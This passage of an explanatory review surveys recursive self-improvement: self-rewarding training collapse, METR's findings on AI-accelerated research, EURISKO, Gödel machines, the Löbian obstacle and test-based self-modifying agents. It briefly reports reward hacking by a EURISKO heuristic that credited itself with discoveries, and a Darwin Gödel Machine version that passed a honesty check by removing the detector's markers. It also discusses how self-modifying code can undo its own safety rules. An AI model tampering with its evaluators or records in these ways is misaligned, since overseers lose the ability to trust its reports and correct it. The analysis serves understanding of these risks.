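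The risk grows if the model also writes its own problems, as in self-play between a "proposer" that sets tasks and a "solver" that attempts them. Harder tasks are more useful for training, but the majority answer is less reliable on them. With 15 votes between two possible answers, the majority is right 79% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but 21% if that chance falls to 40%.

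In the entropy collapse described earlier, rewards came from an external check. Here, the model's own preferences determine the reward, so an answer's small initial lead can reinforce itself. Hwang and Hwang analysed how much exploration is needed to prevent this. Exploration can come from any training term that keeps the probabilities spread over many answers, and a coefficient $c$ sets its strength relative to the reward.

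They found three regimes:

- At low values of $c$, only collapsed models are stable, so training ends with one dominant answer.
- At high values, only models that spread their probability over many answers are stable.
- In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on where the model starts.

The boundaries depend on the reward. The table covers a problem with ten possible answers and exploration that makes their probabilities more equal. The last two rows use groups of 16 samples.

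| What earns the reward | Only collapse is stable below | Only a spread is stable above |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another sample, idealised | 0.100 | 0.278 |
| Agreement with the rest of the group | 0.0875 | 0.243 |
| Matching the group's majority | 0.363 | 0.766 |

The majority reward needs three to four times as much exploration as the agreement reward. In the idealised case, the boundaries come from a short formula. If the leading answer has probability $M$ below one half and $n-1$ others share the rest equally, exploration prevents collapse when

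$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$$

With ten answers, that requires $c$ above 0.178 when the leading answer has 20% of the probability and above 0.233 when it has 30%. Exploration is therefore most effective early in training. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

Exploration that treats all answers alike can't turn a wrong majority into a right one, because it doesn't change which answers are more common. It can only keep the right answer among the samples so that another method can select it. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. It also made single answers less accurate than under ordinary TTRL, which is consistent with the ten-problem example.

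The bonus had to be about two to three times as strong to work when it was added after GRPO's division by the standard deviation rather than before it. Hwang and Hwang's theory treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Even so, the bonus strength needed in the MATH-500 test was close to their prediction.

### AI research that AI helps to do

AI development has sped up as AI systems have done more of the work, which suggests that recursive improvement does not always stall. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026.

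The most direct evidence comes from two November 2026 reports by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks models' "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year.

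In the other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the feedback that early writers on recursive self-improvement had in mind, in which a better system speeds up the work of building the next one.

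Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had also criticised the company's earlier evidence in a May 2026 review, which concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR said the report relied on a staff survey that was small and not very detailed, and overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research.

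The amount of code is an even weaker guide to the speed of research. If half the time on a project goes to work other than coding, and that work can't go any faster, instant coding would only double the pace. Kwa has separately modelled how the growth in Anthropic's code output relates to the speed of its researchers, but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

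Taken together, METR's reports are strong evidence against the claim that recursive improvement must stall as soon as AI does much of the work. They provide little evidence about closed loops, because Anthropic's loop isn't closed. Almost all the systems in Chen and colleagues' survey also rely on people to check the results and decide what to deploy. The term "self-improvement" obscures this human involvement. For example, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if outside verifiers choose what the model learns from.

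A model can generate nearly all of its own training material and still improve if external tests, rather than its own ratings, are used to choose which outputs to train on, as in the bug-fixing case. Go programs can improve by playing themselves because the rules of the game determine who won.

Computation alone can't give a model information about the outside world that its data and background knowledge don't contain. That information has to come from fresh data. A model may discover a new proof or a better Go strategy by working out what follows from rules it already has, but finding out whether a drug works takes a trial.

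Human researchers decide which problems are worth solving and whether a test still measures what matters, which is harder to automate. Chen and colleagues identify this choice of direction as the main reason people are still involved. METR's clearest findings concern tasks with well-defined goals or checkable answers, where human direction matters least, although METR also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score.

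Zenil and colleagues argue that open-ended improvement would eventually require a system to improve its own evaluators. An evaluator built by the model it judges could miss the same errors as that model, and selection would then favour those errors. Evidence from outside both, such as a failed experiment, would have to be able to override them.

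## Theories of stalling in self-modifying programs

Programs that tried to improve themselves stalled long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by making small changes to concepts it already had. A short piece of code in the programming language LISP defined each concept. Changing multiplication to require that both inputs be the same number, for instance, gives squaring. AM used a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to suggest what to explore and to score how interesting the results were.

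### Why AM and EURISKO ran down

AM started from elementary set theory and reached number theory, but then it largely stopped making discoveries. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) attribute this to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics suited to the new fields it opened up.

Lenat first expected to solve this by making heuristics another subject for AM to explore. But he reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the changes that had worked on mathematical concepts almost always turned good heuristics into useless ones. He concluded that AM had benefited from a close relationship between LISP and mathematics, which made a small change to the code likely to produce another meaningful concept. A heuristic was a large piece of code with no such relationship to its meaning, so a small change usually ruined it.

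This explanation is plausible, but it comes mainly from AM's author. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

EURISKO, Lenat's next program, divided each heuristic into dozens of "slots" for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot was more likely to produce a different but usable rule. The program now stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so they could also modify each other.

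One of the slots held a concept's "worth", on a scale that went up to 1,000. The journalist George Johnson describes how these values changed as EURISKO designed fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. The energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that armour easily stopped it.

Heuristics gained worth by contributing to valuable discoveries, so EURISKO had to record which ones deserved credit. In one run that Lenat (1981) logged, a task to find examples of perfect squares carries a note crediting heuristic H7. One heuristic that EURISKO had created added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Its worth rose almost to the maximum, although it had found nothing itself. Heuristics could have tampered in the same way with any safeguard written in the same code, so the eventual remedy was a small protected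 layer that they couldn't modify.

EURISKO could also rewrite the code that chose its next task, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs. It had more success with recording how much time and memory each function normally used, which let it detect possible infinite loops.

EURISKO could also run out of ideas. In one run, the list of tasks for the game Traveller shrank until, days later, the program merged it back into the list for games in general. Lenat had designed EURISKO to stay with a topic through dull periods because discoveries tend to come in bursts. A program that switched topics whenever progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries in many fields, much like a reasoning model that drops each approach too early.

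### Waiting for a proof

A program can avoid harmful rewrites by making only those it has proved beneficial. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based the Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, on this idea. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026), a paper on recursive self-improvement, sets out the machine's rules in detail.

The machine starts with two programs. One works on its ordinary tasks, and the other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting state, its environment and the rewards it can earn. Before it rewrites itself at time $t_1$, it must prove that

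$$u(\text{rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{do not rewrite at } t_1)$$

where $u$ is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. If it finds a proof before $t_1$, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine compares rewriting itself now with continuing to search, which includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. A proof in favour of rewriting now therefore shows that it is better than waiting for another rewrite. If the axioms are consistent and the machine can express its utility formally, every rewrite it makes is globally optimal in this sense.

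Even with that guarantee, the machine might never rewrite itself. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps with only two choices at each. An exhaustive search might have to check about $10^{30}$ candidates, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion per second. By then the time $t_1$ named in the theorem would have passed, and the machine would need a new proof. A better search can find some proofs sooner, but it can't help when no proof exists.

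The machine also can't always determine whether a proof exists, because a failed search leaves open whether the next candidate will work. The original task program keeps running in the meantime, so the machine still does its job while its self-improvement stalls, possibly forever.

### Why proof isn't enough to trust a successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a simpler agent to show that even an obviously safe rewrite may have no proof. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted program can suggest another action $a$, but it must supply a proof that

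$$\mathrm{EU}(a) \ge \mathrm{EU}(\text{fallback})$$

where EU is expected utility. A separate program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor that works the same way and uses the same axioms and rules of proof, $T$. The successor will either use its fallback or take an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good. It seems to follow that the successor can't do worse than its fallback. But this assumes that whatever $T$ proves is true. If $\Box\varphi$ stands for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the agent needs to prove

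$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for the relevant statements $\varphi$, using only $T$.

Löb's theorem shows what goes wrong. In plain words, a consistent system of proof can't promise that a statement is true if provable, unless it can already prove the statement itself. The theorem applies to any system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Such a system can express a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$ is true". The argument then runs as follows:

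1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves what $L$ means, namely $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
2. If $T$ proves $L$, it can also prove that it does, which is $\Box L$.
3. Together these give a proof of $\varphi$. So if $T$ proves $L$, it proves $\varphi$.
4. By assumption, $\varphi$ is true if $T$ proves it. So if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$ is true.
5. That is exactly what $L$ means, and $T$ can carry out this whole argument. So $T$ proves $L$.
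6. By steps 3 and 5, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is a false statement such as $0 = 1$, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

For the agent, $\varphi$ is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the fallback. If $T$ could prove, for every action, that $\varphi$ is true whenever $T$ proves it, then by Löb's theorem $T$ would prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. A sound system can't prove this if some actions are worse, so the agent can't justify the successor by this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

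Despite the obstacle, an agent can still approve a successor if it can work out what the successor will do in each situation and check those actions one by one. But this is of little use in the case Fallenstein and Soares consider in *Vingean Reflection*, where later versions may be far more intelligent than the agent. The agent then needs a general reason to trust the successor's proofs.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle and a stranger one. Even if it doesn't rewrite itself, it can't prove that its future self will reason consistently. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the future self might accept any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

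In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb’s theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so the theorem is still relevant when computing power is limited.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that could trust its own proof system would have a different problem. Yudkowsky described it in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and doesn't care when. In each round it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces exactly the same choice in the next round. It waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. It reasons as follows:

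1. Suppose I wait. In the next round, I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I press it, the button gets pressed.
3. If I wait again, I will have proved that the button still gets pressed eventually. Whatever I prove is true, so it does.
4. The button gets pressed either way, so I can wait now.

The agent waits. The next round is identical, so it waits again, and it never presses the button.

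The third step depends on the agent's trust in its own future proofs, which is the principle $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ applied to the system the agent itself uses. The agent needed the same principle to approve a successor. An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't take that step. It has no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox. However, the same lack of self-trust stops the agent from making useful rewrites.

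A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that it seems unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite decision problems. The paradox depends on an unlimited future and on delay not reducing the value of pressing the button. If that value fell by 1% each round, waiting would be worth at most 0.99, compared with 1 for pressing immediately, so the fourth step would fail. With a deadline, the agent would have to press the button by the last round. The paradox is therefore more useful as a test of rules for self-trust than as a prediction about real machines.

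These results concern idealised agents, and none of them explains why a language model repeats tokens. The agent in the paradox waits because it has a proof that waiting is safe, while a model in a verbatim loop repeats itself because the next copy has become the most probable text. A reasoning model that keeps putting off its answer may look similar to the agent, but it isn't checking proofs about its future behaviour.

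The relevance of these theories to practical systems is disputed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, says in a reply included in a document from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. Fallenstein and Soares argue that a self-improving system would probably use formal logic when it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs, and the paradox has already been found in one probabilistic system.

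### Trusting a little less

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker system of proof. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites it reaches $T_0$ and can't use the argument again, and starting with a higher $T_n$ only increases the number of rewrites before this happens.

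Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to continue the chain indefinitely. In their construction, each system trusts the next one only if the number $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard version of set theory. Each system can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers, which keeps it from trusting itself completely. A drawback is that the first system proves that ZF contains a contradiction. Hardly any mathematician believes this, and it would be an odd assumption for a reliable agent.

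Fallenstein later found an infinite chain of systems that prove only true statements. Each system $T_n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$ only about claims that some computable property holds at every step, such as "for every $t$, the AI does not destroy the world up to time $t$." If such a claim is false, a finite calculation can show it, whereas no finite wait can refute "the button will eventually be pressed."

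To use this chain, Fallenstein and Soares rewrote the comparison between a proposed action and the fallback. Let $r_t$ and $f_t$ be the rewards that the two would earn at step $t$, each between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma_t$ be the weight that the agent gives to that step. The weights have a finite sum. The proposed action is at least as good overall exactly when, for all $m$ and $n$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t r_t + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t f_t$$

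The second sum is the most that the proposed action could still earn after step $m$. Each choice of $m$ and $n$ therefore gives an inequality that the agent can check, as long as the rewards and weights are computable. The agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but only if it gives less and less weight to the distant future. This approach doesn't cover an agent that doesn't care when the button is pressed. Fallenstein and Soares describe their solutions as partial and the general problem as open.

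Another approach replaces proof with degrees of belief. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents Paul Christiano's method, in which a system assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. The method was meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox reappears in almost the same form.

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced logical induction in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements. The prices must not let any efficient betting strategy make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A system that meets this condition comes to trust its later beliefs, roughly in the sense that if it learns it will be 90% sure of a statement, it becomes about 90% sure now.

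This kind of trust is approximate, so it doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. Logical induction is also only a method for forming beliefs, so an agent would need a separate rule for deciding how to act on them, including when to rewrite itself.

The question has since broadened from what an agent can prove to include what it is motivated to do. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. An agent could fail this test by wanting to change its properties, even if its logic allowed it to approve a faithful successor.

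### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), developed by researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, is a program that rewrites its own code without having to prove that each change is an improvement. It is a coding agent built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, such as its editing tools, and tests the new version on programming problems. Working versions join the archive even if they aren't the best so far, because a mediocre version may lead to better ones.

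Testing changes on a benchmark removes the wait for a proof. The system's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. But a benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof. If each accepted change independently had a 1% chance of causing damage that the tests missed, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 changes did so.

A system can also learn to pass a test without achieving the test's purpose. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to reduce how often an agent falsely reported using a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. EURISKO's heuristic had exploited the same weakness about forty years earlier by changing the record of credit for discoveries to raise its own worth.

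Zhang and colleagues describe two later systems that judge versions differently. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term value of a version's line of descendants, since a version that scores well now may not lead to further improvement. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators along with its agents, one period at a time, so that the target does not move constantly. Changing the evaluators addresses the risk that a fixed test will stop being useful, but it means the evaluators can go wrong too.

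Löb's theorem does not limit self-improvement that relies on testing, because a test does not have to establish that all future reasoning will be sound. If such a system stalls, the likely causes are practical, such as a weak test or a lack of useful variations. Practical causes also likely explain the stalling of models that endlessly rewrote their own prompts and of those that trained on their own unfiltered outputs.

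### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose another explanation, that a system may stall because it lacks an adequate description of itself. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's suggestion that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. A machine that reproduces itself needs a description of itself, which it uses as building instructions and also copies for its offspring.

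They argue that self-improvement has a similar threshold, at the point where a program can simulate its own operation. Their construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure $f$ that turns every program into another program, there is a program $e$ that behaves exactly like its transformed version:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Here $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. Zhang and colleagues let $f$ simulate a program for at most $T$ steps, evaluate the result and produce a modified program. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to its own source code. Without the limit of $T$ steps, a simulation might never end, and $f$ would produce no output.

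Their paper contains both theorems and broader claims:

| Claim | Status | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A program of this design can turn itself into any other program | Proved | Some path exists, but the program may never take it |
| Complete self-modification requires this design | Proved | The program gets no copy of its code from outside and computes every edit itself |
| No procedure can always tell whether a rewrite is an improvement | Proved | Particular rewrites may still be easy to judge |
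| One version is equivalent to a Gödel machine | Proved | It must use a Gödel machine's proof search and proof checks |
| Sustained self-modification without human help requires this design | Conjectured | Even then, it might not improve performance |
| Current language models remain below the threshold | Judgement from a literature review | The evidence is mixed, and no single measure of the threshold exists |

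The first theorem is weaker than it sounds. In its proof, the program goes through every possible piece of stored text in order, accepting each change, until it reaches the target program and installs it. This shows that the program can change any part of its code, but blind enumeration is a hopeless way to find improvements.

The second theorem's assumptions exclude most real coding agents, because these agents can read their own source code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system doesn't need an internal self-description, but they don't consider its self-modification autonomous. Their proof also treats even an empty edit as writing out the whole program again. A program that changes one line in place needn't reproduce the rest, so the proof doesn't clearly apply to it.

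The equivalence with the Gödel machine extends to its weaknesses. A version that rewrites itself only after finding a proof may wait forever, and Fallenstein and Soares' objections also apply to it. Zhang and colleagues avoid the Löbian obstacle in their general design by requiring only approximate trust over the limited simulation, but this gives up the guarantee that every rewrite is optimal.

The conjecture would explain why closed loops of self-improvement tend to stall, but so would an unreliable evaluator, and the paper includes no experiment that separates the two explanations. A direct test would compare how long systems keep improving when they share the same evaluator and differ only in how much access they have to their own workings.

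The first theorem implies that if a program can rewrite all of its own code, no safety rule stored in that code is permanently secure, and neither is the evaluator that enforces it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the protection for such a rule must be outside the program, in hardware, a separate controlling program or human oversight. EURISKO's protected layer was an early version of this precaution.
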